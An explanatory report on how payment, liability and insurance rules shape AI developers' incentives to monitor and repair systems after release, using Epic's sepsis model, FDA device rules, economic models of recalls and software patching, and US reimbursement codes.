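# How payment and liability rules shape developers' investment in post-deployment safety

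## What safety work after release involves and who could pay for it

Post-deployment safety work means monitoring an AI system once it is in use, investigating faults, and updating, restricting or withdrawing the system in response. AI systems need more of this work than ordinary products because their accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble the data used to build them, and that resemblance can fade even if the software doesn't change. The work costs money, and the firm best placed to do it may earn nothing from it, so rules on payment, liability and insurance affect whether anyone does it.

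Most experience with safety work after release comes from medicine, where regulators, health insurers and courts have dealt with faulty products for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a legal category that includes many medical AI systems. Price (2026) observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that regulators treat most medical technologies as stable after review, but that AI does not fit this assumption because the same system can perform differently between hospitals and from year to year.

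### One sepsis predictor, from release to replacement

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals use software to flag patients at risk. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. A score of 6 set off an alert at the University of Michigan's hospital, and many other hospitals set the threshold at 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

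Safety work begins with a log of what the system predicted and what then happened to the patient. Storing the predictions costs little, but establishing what happened costs more because someone has to supply the label, the correct answer against which to check each prediction. For sepsis, the best label comes from physicians who read the patient's chart. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used an automated rule instead, as large studies must. They acknowledge that the rule counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses septic patients whom nobody treated. They also note that alerts may prompt clinicians to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

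The next step is to notice that something is wrong. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts across four health systems in the week that began 21 days before the first COVID-19 case and the week that began 21 days after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

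The 2021 team did not measure whether the model's predictions became less accurate. They noted that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, and sicker patients would set off more alerts even if the model worked as designed. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, however, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that withdrew the model. Price's statement that sepsis predictors "grew dramatically worse" in 2020 rests on their letter. The alert counts are consistent with their account but do not prove it.

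Drift is a change in a system's performance after release caused by changes in patients, users, data or surroundings. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the same patient characteristics come to mean something different. Michigan may have had both at once. Much smaller events can also cause drift. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that has learned to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If hospital policy then calls for the test more often, the order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis and the model gets worse.

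Without a pandemic, drift is slow and easy to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its training period. A ward would be unlikely to notice one extra missed case, so finding the drift takes ongoing measurement, with data analysts and fresh labels every year.

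Once a problem has been noticed, someone has to find its cause. Finlayson and colleagues list many possible causes, including a new laboratory test, a different scanner, an update to the record system, and a merger that brings in rural patients. In one of their examples, hospitals recorded sepsis more often because reimbursement for it had risen. Tracing the cause takes people who understand both the clinic and the model, and the evidence is usually split between the developer, which has the code, and the hospital, which has the patient records. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed periodic retesting that would not require hospitals to see the code or manufacturers to see the records.

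Epic released a second version of the model in 2022 to address criticism that went beyond the pandemic episode. Several outside evaluations had found that the first version was poor at distinguishing septic patients from others. One suspected reason was that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect infection. The new version uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients' records. The repair took engineers' time, and tuning requires these records from every site. Computing is probably a small expense for a model of this kind, but it can be the main expense for a large language model. Price cites estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train a new flagship model.

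The next step is testing. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who will not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site, and the second between 0.82 and 0.92. Even so, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so no developer can run one test on behalf of every hospital. The safest method would have been to run and compare both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the four sites could not do this because they depended on the alerts for care.

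An improved model protects patients only after hospitals install it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) followed the first version in two county emergency departments through 2023, a year after the second came out. The first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

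The last resort is withdrawal, which a hospital can carry out in a day. The hospital then loses a tool that staff may rely on, and the developer loses sales if it charges for use or by subscription. At Michigan, the hospital itself switched off the alerts.

### How an update reaches the market

When FDA regulates an AI system as a medical device, its developer cannot always release a fix as freely as the maker of a phone app can. Some changes need a new filing, usually through the 510(k) pathway, in which the developer shows that the updated product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one already on the market, called the predicate. Because each product is compared only with its predicate, differences can accumulate until a product is very different from the first in the chain. Price calls this "predicate creep" and mentions a system for finding abnormalities in breast MRI scans that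 served as the predicate for one that looks at CT scans of the brain.

The second route is the predetermined change control plan, which a developer submits with the original application. The plan states which modifications the developer expects to make and how it will make them and evaluate their effects. Once FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the developer can carry out the listed updates without a new application. Price takes an example from FDA's guidance, a system that helps clinicians assess skin lesions. Its plan could let the developer add new smartphone cameras that meet set specifications, after technical validation, but not sell a version for patients to use on themselves, because that would change the intended use.

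FDA raised the idea of predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, published draft guidance in 2023 and issued final guidance in December 2024, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The plans do not yet cover systems that change their own parameters in use, and Price reports that FDA has authorised no such systems.

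A plan saves a developer from having to submit a filing and wait for an answer before repairing a drifting product. It suits predictable maintenance, such as retraining on newer data, better than repairs to unforeseen faults. Epic's change to a different statistical method, for example, would have been hard to list in advance. A plan also permits updates without requiring them, so the developer saves money on each update it makes but still needs a reason to make it.

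### What the public record catches

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held more than 1,350 entries on 13 January 2026, by Price's count. The agency updated the list on 4 September, according to FDA's *CDRH New*, and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the new total at 1,614, of which 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway. These totals count authorisations. They do not show how many hospitals use a device or whether it still works as it did when cleared. They are also not evidence that patients do better, because 510(k) clearance is based on equivalence. The list also undercounts medical AI. FDA has described it as not exhaustive, the agency adds new devices only after publishing their decision summaries, and the list excludes software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

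The main public source on device faults is FDA's database of adverse-event reports, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual clinicians and patients do not have to report anything. Across all devices, manufacturers file almost 97% of the reports, and almost a third arrive late. The public therefore relies largely on the firm that sells a device for information about its faults.

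Babic and colleagues assembled 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. Price puts the number at five. The paper's breakdown does not support so high a share, because the four product codes (FDA's labels for types of device) with the most reports hold 776 of the 943, or 82%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, with 63% coming from two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor.

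That concentration is weak evidence of which devices are dangerous. Nobody knows how often clinicians and patients used each product, so the counts can't be converted into rates, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the two firms may be more diligent about reporting. A low count doesn't show that a device is safe either. One remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, and both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended staff.

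The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 73% lack information on whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports record a death, and in both the text indicates that the device was not the cause. More seriously, the system collects only reports of single incidents. The same paper gives the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly wrong, but no individual prediction counts as a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Drift produces this kind of error, and a developer has no way to report it in MAUDE even if it wants to.

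*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events, 79 of them (43.4%) within a year of clearance. That is about double the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43.4% is a share of recall events. Only 60 of the 950 devices had any recall, several more than once, and 96.6% of all devices had none in their first year after clearance. Early recalls are consistent with weak testing before sale, and devices without reported clinical validation did have higher odds of recall. But a firm that monitors its product closely will also recall it sooner, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved.

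*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer count, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The study also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the recalled devices, so about half of the recalled devices did not appear in the records that are supposed to give warning.

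Recall counts also leave out routine repairs. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that firms had not labelled as recalls, and these may be common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had gone through version updates. The number of those updates that corrected a safety problem is unknown.

FDA has started to ask for more monitoring after release. In non-binding draft guidance from 2025, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, it told manufacturers that they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In 2026 it published a discussion paper, also non-binding, on devices that use generative AI. The paper set out several options for monitoring in proportion to risk, and FDA took comments on it until 19 October.

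### The parties and the three levers

The developer is the firm that builds the AI system and can change it, which in the sepsis case is Epic. The deployer is the hospital, company or agency that uses the system on or for other people. In health care, the payer is a public or private health insurer, such as Medicare, the US federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. The patient, or outside medicine the user or customer, bears the harm when the system fails. The liability insurer, a different business from the payer, sells developers and deployers policies that cover claims by injured people.

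In this case, different parties had the knowledge and the power to act. Michigan's nurses could see the alerts multiply, and the hospital could silence them but not rebuild the model. Epic could rebuild it but had no staff at the bedside. Neither had much financial reason to tell the other what it knew. Price notes that hospitals gain no particular benefit from sharing performance data and that health insurers rarely reimburse the cost of monitoring. With general AI systems (models or agents usable for many tasks), the deployer is usually also the payer, and the developer may know very little about what the system is doing in any one place.

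Payment is the first of three levers that could change this. A payer decides whether to pay for a product at all (coverage) and, separately, how much to pay. It may pay a fixed fee for each use, whatever the result (per-use payment), or make part of the payment depend on measured results (outcome payment). Or it may cover the product on condition that somebody collects data on its effects (coverage with evidence development).

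Liability puts pressure on firms through the threat of having to compensate people they injure. Under negligence, a firm is responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is responsible for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove it was careless. The law may also impose post-sale duties to warn about, update or recall a product. All of these rules put less pressure on a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause.

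Insurance moves the cost of such claims to the insurer in return for a premium. That can produce moral hazard, in which the insured firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers can respond by monitoring the firm's conduct and setting its premium accordingly, or by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes coverage for a named kind of loss. An exclusion for harm from AI would put the cost back on the developer or the hospital, if it had the money to pay.

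## The economics of finding and fixing faults after sale

A firm monitors the products it has sold when monitoring saves or earns it more money than it spends. It counts harm to other people only to the extent that it has to pay for that harm. A developer may therefore skip safety work whose benefits to society as a whole would well exceed its cost.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of developing a fault in any year, and the fault does $5m of harm if nobody finds it. Monitoring costs $0.4m a year and allows a $0.3m fix that avoids 80% of the harm, or $4m. Society's expected gain from finding and fixing the fault is 0.2 × (4 − 0.3) = $0.74m a year, which is more than monitoring costs.

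The developer's own gain from monitoring is smaller. If it bears a share s of the harm, through damages, refunds or lost customers, its expected gain in millions of dollars is 0.2 × (4s − 0.3) = 0.8s − 0.06. That covers the $0.4m cost of monitoring only if s is at least 0.575. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm gains $0.1m, which is $0.3m short, so it would not monitor. It would still repair a fault that somebody else reported, because the fix costs $0.3m and saves it $0.8m.

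A buyer could make up the $0.3m. If the buyer bears the other four fifths of the harm, monitoring is worth $0.64m a year to it, so covering the $0.3m is worthwhile. But the buyer has to tie the money to monitoring, because adding the same sum to the general price would not change the developer's incentive to monitor. If 100 hospitals split the $0.64m benefit equally, each gains $6,400 a year and has good reason to let the others pay.

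Finding a fault can also cost the developer money, for instance by creating evidence for people already harmed. If discovery adds $0.5m to its expected damages, the developer's gain falls to 0.8s − 0.16 and the threshold rises to 0.7. Society's gain stays at $0.74m, because the extra damages only move money from the developer to the people it harmed.

### Why the price does not settle the matter

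*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes the simplest economic model of product safety, in which buyers can see how careful the firm has been and know as much about the risk as it does. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from the price they will pay. Even a firm with no legal liability therefore bears the harm through a lower price and chooses the level of care that minimizes production cost plus harm, so liability would add only legal fees.

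The result depends on the firm learning nothing new between the sale and the accident. If a firm discovers a danger after customers have paid, the price can no longer adjust. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, contrasts this with the period before sale, when makers of safe products have reason to advertise their safety and buyers grow suspicious of firms that stay silent. After the sale, firms no longer face this pressure, and in her model a firm without liability never warns customers. Concern for future sales may soften this in practice. A developer selling subscriptions, for example, can lose a customer next year, but only if the customer finds out about the fault.

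The simple model also applies only if the buyer is the person who gets hurt. A hospital buying a sepsis predictor will lower the price it is willing to pay by the cost of the harm it expects to pay for, which may be much less than the cost of the harm to its patients.

Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, model when a seller with market power will refuse a contract that makes it pay for accidents. In their model, heavy users have more accidents. If heavy users also benefit more from the product, even after subtracting their accident losses, the seller wants to charge them more than light users. Accident payments would work against this, because heavy users would collect them most often. So the seller disclaims liability and designs the product for its lightest users, who care least about safety. Hua and Spier conclude that the law has to impose liability in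 such markets because private contracts will not. Their examples include table saws and online services whose heavy users are more exposed to data leaks.

### Recalls, refunds and warnings

In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that two customers had been unable to turn off the gas on a small grill. It traced nearly 1,000 buyers through credit-card records and offered each a refund of the $200 price plus a $50 gift certificate. Customers returned all but two of the grills. Spier begins with this case and asks whether firms motivated only by profit would do the same.

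In her model, a manufacturer sells a product and then privately learns the expected harm from each unit, while customers learn how much they value the product. Ideally, the manufacturer would contact customers whenever the expected harm is large enough to justify the expense, and everyone who values the product at less than that harm would stop using it.

Under strict liability, customers who know they will be fully compensated for harm have no reason to stop using a faulty product, so the manufacturer has to buy it back. Suppose the amounts customers value the product at are spread evenly from $100 to $300, and the expected harm turns out to be $200 a unit. The half who value it at less than $200 should stop using it, and an offer of $200 would persuade them. But a higher offer also goes to customers who would have accepted less. The manufacturer does best by offering $150, where the saving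 from getting one more unit back equals the extra paid for the other returned units, and only a quarter of customers accept.

The manufacturer also makes buyback offers too rarely. The $150 offer saves it an average of $12.50 per customer but is worth $18.75 per customer to society, because a customer who values the product at $110 also gains by accepting $150. If reaching each customer costs $15, the manufacturer makes no offer, even though a buyback would be worthwhile for society.

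Spier compares this with a post-sale duty to warn, under which the manufacturer pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Customers who have been warned bear their own harm, so they stop using the product when they should, and the manufacturer warns them because staying silent would cost it more. In the model, this rule gives the ideal result, followed by strict liability and then no liability. But a court applying the rule has to know the risk, the value customers place on the product and the cost of reaching them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, a court needs to see only the injuries.

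Daughety and Reinganum add legal costs to a simpler version of the model, in which all customers value the product equally. The ranking holds when legal costs are moderate, but if lawsuits are expensive enough, strict liability can do worse than no liability.

*Product Recall and Liability* (Hua 2011) compares rules for how much a firm owes customers who are hurt after ignoring a recall. If the firm owes them as much as if it had never issued a recall, it may recall too seldom or pay too little towards the cost of returning the product. If customers lose their claims by ignoring the recall, more of them send the product back, which can make a recall more expensive and the firm less willing to start one. Hua finds that neither rule always leads to more recalls or a better outcome overall. He also considers reducing the firm's liability after a recall without ending it. Software developers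 face a similar question when customers stay on an old version, as many hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis model.

### Safety before sale and repair after it

A firm that expects to repair faults later has less reason to prevent them. Chen and Hua (2012) model this in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*. A firm first invests in quality, then sells, then may learn that quality is low and carry out a remedy such as a recall. Raising its liability makes it more willing to act after sale, which weakens its reason to invest beforehand. They call this the substitution effect. Higher liability also has an output effect. Customers are more willing to buy because they know the firm will have to look after them, so the firm sells more units and gains more from each improvement made before sale.

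As liability rises from a low level, a firm's investment before sale can increase and then, beyond some point, decrease. Chen and Hua find that full liability tends to be best for society when a low-quality product can do serious harm, and that partial liability can be best otherwise. The firm itself always prefers full liability, because having to pay for harm in effect commits it to repairing the product, and customers will pay for that commitment.

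The worked example shows how strongly monitoring can substitute for testing. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of a fault by spending $0.3m a year on more thorough testing. If nobody monitors, this saves $0.5m of expected harm and is worth doing. If somebody does monitor, each fault costs only $1.3m, including the fix and the harm that monitoring fails to prevent, so halving the chance saves $0.13m and the extra testing is not worthwhile. Monitoring alone costs society $0.66m a year in total, compared with $0.8m for the extra testing alone and $0.83m for both.

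Spier reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In her model, firms invest most in safe design when they have no liability, less under strict liability and least under the duty to warn, but society does best under the duty to warn and worst with no liability. Firms without liability invest the most because their customers know they will never be warned of a fault, and so pay a large premium for a product that is safe to begin with. A fall in testing before release is therefore not in itself evidence that a liability rule has failed.

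All of this assumes that customers can see how safe the design is. Spier notes that if they can't, the duty to warn gives a firm little reason to build a safe product, because a firm that warns pays for the warning but not for the injuries. Strict liability may then work better. Hospitals buying a predictor are probably closer to customers who can't see how safe the design is, as the wide adoption of the first Epic model suggests.

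Testing and monitoring are not always substitutes. A developer that builds in logging before release makes every later investigation cheaper, and the models do not include that kind of preparation.

### When a repair brings in lawsuits

Drug recalls can raise a manufacturer's expected damages, as discovery did by $0.5m in the worked example. When Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, nobody had yet sued over it, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) uses this case and Merck's 2004 withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx to argue that fear of liability can keep dangerous products on sale.

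He starts with a result that favours strict liability. If everyone can tell which injuries the product caused, the firm owes the same for past sales whatever it does next. Only future harm depends on its decision, so it recalls the product exactly when it should.

The result no longer holds when causes are hard to establish, as with a heart attack that might have come from a pill or from diet. Let V be the value of continued sales, q the probability that the product is harmful, H the harm, π the fraction of injured users whose injury the product really caused, and α the ratio of past to future sales. A recall is socially desirable when V is less than πqH. Without a recall, the firm pays for the fraction π of past and future injuries. A recall prevents future harm but serves as an admission that the product is harmful, and Ben-Shahar assumes that every injured past user then sues and wins.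 The firm therefore recalls only if V is less than qH × [π − α(1 − π)]. This threshold is always lower than the socially desirable one, so the firm recalls too rarely.

Suppose a product causes a $750 harm with probability 0.2, so the expected harm, qH, is $150, and let π be 0.8. A recall is socially desirable if the product is worth less than $120. If past sales equal future sales, the firm recalls only if the product is worth less than $90. If past sales are four times future sales, the firm's threshold falls to zero, and it never recalls voluntarily, however dangerous the product is. The gap between the firm's threshold and the socially desirable one widens the longer a product has been in use.

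The firm also has too little incentive to do research. If the product in this example is worth $130, it should stay on the market until someone knows more. A study that settled the matter would be worth $94 per unit of future sales to society but only $64 to the firm, again assuming equal past and future sales, so the firm would turn down a study that cost $80 per unit. Liability for risks discovered later therefore discourages safety research in this case, although some courts have hoped it would encourage it.

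Ben-Shahar proposes reducing what a firm owes after a recall, ideally to the fraction π, so that a recall costs it nothing extra. Courts would struggle to estimate π, so he considers cruder substitutes. One is the US rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof of fault. This helps only in part, because a recall still alerts people who had not thought of suing. He doubts that extra damages for deliberate delay would work, because a court would have to establish what the firm knew and when.

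The argument is strongest for injuries with many possible causes, such as sepsis deaths in a hospital. Its weak point is the assumption that every past user wins their claim after a recall. If a recall raises the success rate of claims only slightly, the distortion is also slight.

A regulator can discourage investigation in the same way. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate harm before launch, which lowers the chance that the launch succeeds, or leave the regulator to investigate once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets a product stay on sale when nobody has established what harm it does, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. A firm could escape the ban by establishing the harm, but the fine would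 then take its whole profit. Either way, the firm does not investigate. This result holds when fines, bans and the regulator's budget are set to produce the best decisions after launch, and encouraging firms to investigate means accepting somewhat worse ones. Figueroa and colleagues mostly have in mind products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. Unlike the firm in their model, a developer that can repair its product can use evidence of harm to fix it.

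### Testing, learning and withdrawal

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model safety as something people learn about gradually. Nobody knows at first whether a product is good or bad for society. The firm can pay for experiments before release, and use of the product provides more evidence afterwards. The best policy is to drop the product if confidence in it falls below a low threshold during testing, release it if confidence rises above a high one, and withdraw it if confidence later falls below a threshold in between. The firm in the model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without intervention it releases the product at once and never withdraws it.

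Liability for harm brings the firm's choices closer to these cut-offs, but corrects them fully only if the firm also collects the whole benefit of a good product. Suppose that a good product is worth 10 a year to society, of which the firm earns 5, and that a bad one costs society 20. A firm liable for the full 20 weighs a gain of 5 against a loss of 20, and withdraws the product too readily. Cutting its loss to 10 restores society's ratio of gain to loss, so the firm makes the right withdrawal decision. But both stakes are now half of society's, so the firm has less to gain from learning whether the product is good. It therefore experiments too little before release and releases too early.

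Henry and colleagues recommend a mix of regulation and liability that depends on how much a product benefits the public beyond what the firm earns from it. If that benefit is small, they recommend that a regulator set approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and that liability be used to discourage excessive experimentation. If it is large, as with many drugs, they recommend no liability and lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. Medical AI could fall into either group, depending on how much of the benefit its developers manage to charge for.

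The model leaves out much of post-deployment safety work. It assumes that evidence after release arrives on its own and everyone sees it, so nobody needs an incentive to monitor, and that withdrawal is the only remedy. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, add a cost of undoing an activity once it has begun, and ask when a regulator should promise not to review its approval later. Software is usually easy to switch off, which weakens the case for such a promise, although switching it off may be hard for a hospital that has arranged its staff around an alert.

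### Developers that cannot pay

The calculations so far assume that a firm can pay whatever it owes. Suppose the developer in the worked example is liable for all the harm but has only $1m. If the fault goes unnoticed, the developer owes $5m and pays $1m. If it finds and fixes the fault, it still owes and pays $1m for the harm that the fix did not prevent. The fix prevents $4m of harm but saves the developer nothing. This is called the judgment-proof problem. With these numbers, the developer needs about $3.3m in assets before monitoring is worth its cost, even under full liability.

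Even a rich firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes if that harm is large enough. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars that may carry a small risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that making the firm pay more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents can raise welfare by discouraging designs that give the AI too much control, even when it reduces research. Such a rule can bring research that lowers risk in general to an efficient level, but not research aimed only at the extreme risk, where liability is weakest.

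Fines don't solve the problem of firms that can't pay damages, because those firms can't pay fines either. Rules that apply in advance can solve it, because a regulator can require monitoring while the firm still has the money for it. Henry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that combining liability with pre-release regulation improves outcomes when injurers can escape lawsuits, and that the combination is best when injurers differ in wealth.

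Sometimes the deployer can't pay for the harm it causes. Daughety and Reinganum cite a result for consumers who injure third parties and cannot pay the full damages. If the manufacturer has to cover the shortfall and legal costs are small, manufacturers take efficient care. By analogy, a developer that sold to many small clinics would have reason to monitor its product if it had to cover damages the clinics couldn't pay.

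### Where software breaks the models

The recall models describe products that customers hold and may not return. Spier cites an estimate that a third of recalled vehicles are never repaired. One maker recalled a gas heater that had killed almost forty people, then offered $250 apiece for heaters that had cost $35. Even so, more than 7,000 of the 40,000 sold are thought to have stayed in use. A developer that runs software on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without tracing customers or setting a buyback price.

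The cost of a repair then hardly depends on the number of users, but the harm does. If the developer in the worked example doubles its customers, the harm from a fault doubles to $10m, and the share of harm the developer must bear for monitoring to pay falls from 0.575 to about 0.29. Large developers should therefore need less outside incentive to monitor than small ones. But this holds only if monitoring costs stay flat. The sepsis model needed a separate alert threshold and separate patient labels at each site. If monitoring costs double along with the customers, the required share falls only to about 0.54.

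Cheap repairs also change when a firm releases its product. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a software firm that chooses both its release date and how much to spend on patches. Since one patch serves every copy, the firm has reason to release early with more bugs and fix them once it has more customers. A monopolist that sells physical goods at comparable costs releases with fewer bugs and spends less on support afterwards. When two software firms compete, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more patching later. *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that even the software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That may be right for an office program whose users would rather have it early than perfect, but it is unlikely to hold for a product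 whose bugs mostly hurt people who never chose it.

Making the vendor bear more of the cost does not reliably lead to more repair either. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 model, compares software that customers run themselves with software that the vendor hosts. The hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet it releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them. In the worked example a higher s always favours monitoring, but there the product is already on sale. When the vendor also chooses the release date, a change in who bears the cost can alter how faulty the product is at release. Most general AI systems run on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the hosted case is the closer comparison for them.

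Customers who control their software may not install a repair. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, argue that users who can decide whether to apply security updates lack good incentives to do so, and they study vendors that sell versions with and without that right. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) lists other researchers' proposals to make vendors liable for users' costs of installing patches, and to speed up patches by requiring public disclosure of security flaws.

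Users can also do part of the monitoring. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that software producers increasingly rely on customers' error reports to find defects. If such reports cut the cost of monitoring in the worked example from $0.4m to $0.1m, a developer that bore only a fifth of the harm would just break even. This works for faults a user can see. Customers will report a program that crashes, but a single doctor can't spot errors that show up only across many patients.

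A developer may also choose the wrong repair. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes* distinguishes a deep fix, which removes the root cause, from a shallow one, which suppresses the symptom and leaves related bugs to appear later. For a sepsis model that sends too many alerts, raising the alert threshold is a shallow fix and rebuilding the model is a deep one. Suppose the deep fix costs $1m and avoids $4m of harm, while the shallow one costs $0.3m and avoids $2m. The deep fix has the larger net benefit to society, at $3m compared with $1.7m. But a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm would lose $0.2m by making the deep fix and gain $0.1m by making the shallow one, so a buyer that pays for "a fix" without specifying which kind should expect the shallow one.

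Ben-Shahar's argument is weaker when a developer can repair a fault through an unannounced update, because the repair then doesn't invite lawsuits over past harm. This removes one reason to leave the fault alone, but people already harmed may never learn what caused the harm, and other developers learn nothing from the fault.

Finally, an update can introduce a fault of its own. Recall models don't need to allow for this, because a grill that has been returned to the shop can't hurt anyone. Suppose the fix in the worked example carries a one-in-ten chance of a new fault that does another $5m of harm. Monitoring is still worthwhile for society, with an expected gain of $0.64m, but the share of harm the developer must bear for monitoring to be worthwhile to it rises from 0.575 to about 0.66. The effect is stronger if people blame the developer more for what it changed than for what it left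 alone. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm from the old fault and all of the harm from a new one gains exactly nothing from the fix, even if it found the old fault at no cost.

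## Paying for each use of an AI tool

US health insurers mostly either pay a fixed fee each time a doctor or hospital uses a medical AI tool, or pay nothing extra and leave the hospital to cover the cost from its general income. Neither method ties payment to monitoring. The per-use fee comes from a billing system built for procedures and equipment, and software fits into it awkwardly.

### From the insurer to the developer

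US doctors and outpatient clinics bill insurers by listing a code for each service. The main set of codes is Current Procedural Terminology, which the American Medical Association maintains. Insurers usually do not pay a separate fee for software that lacks its own code.

New software often starts with a temporary Category III code. The code lets insurers count how often doctors provide the service, but it has no national price, so each insurer decides whether to pay and how much. It expires after five years unless the association renews it or replaces it with a permanent Category I code. A permanent code requires widespread use and published evidence that the service works, so a developer has good reason to run studies and win customers in those five years. Once the code is permanent, keeping it does not depend on how well the software continues to work.

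Software that measures coronary artery plaque from CT scans took this route, with temporary codes in 2021 and a permanent one, 75577, in 2026. Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments $950.50 for each use in 2026, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). That is the midpoint of the software's Medicare "new technology" class, which covers services with estimated costs of $901 to $1,000.

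For hospital stays, Medicare instead pays a single sum based on the patient's diagnosis and how ill the patient is, and any software the hospital uses comes out of that sum. A hospital can lose money on a new and expensive product until Medicare recalculates the sums, which generally takes two to three years. The new technology add-on payment, which dates from 2001, covers part of the cost in the meantime. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), in *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough Devices*, lists the three standard conditions: the product must be new, the usual payment must be too low to cover it, and it must be a substantial clinical improvement over what already exists. Medicare then pays up to 65% of the product's cost, and only in cases that cost the hospital more than the usual payment.

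In 2020 Medicare made its first such award for AI software, to Viz.ai, whose product checks brain scans for blocked large vessels and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. The award was up to $1,040 per case, which implies a cost of $1,600 per patient. But Viz.ai sold its software by subscription, so the cost per patient depended on how many patients a hospital scanned. For example, a hospital paying $26,000 a year would break even after 25 full add-on payments and gain $1,040 from each one after that. With only 16 full payments, it would be more than $9,000 short.

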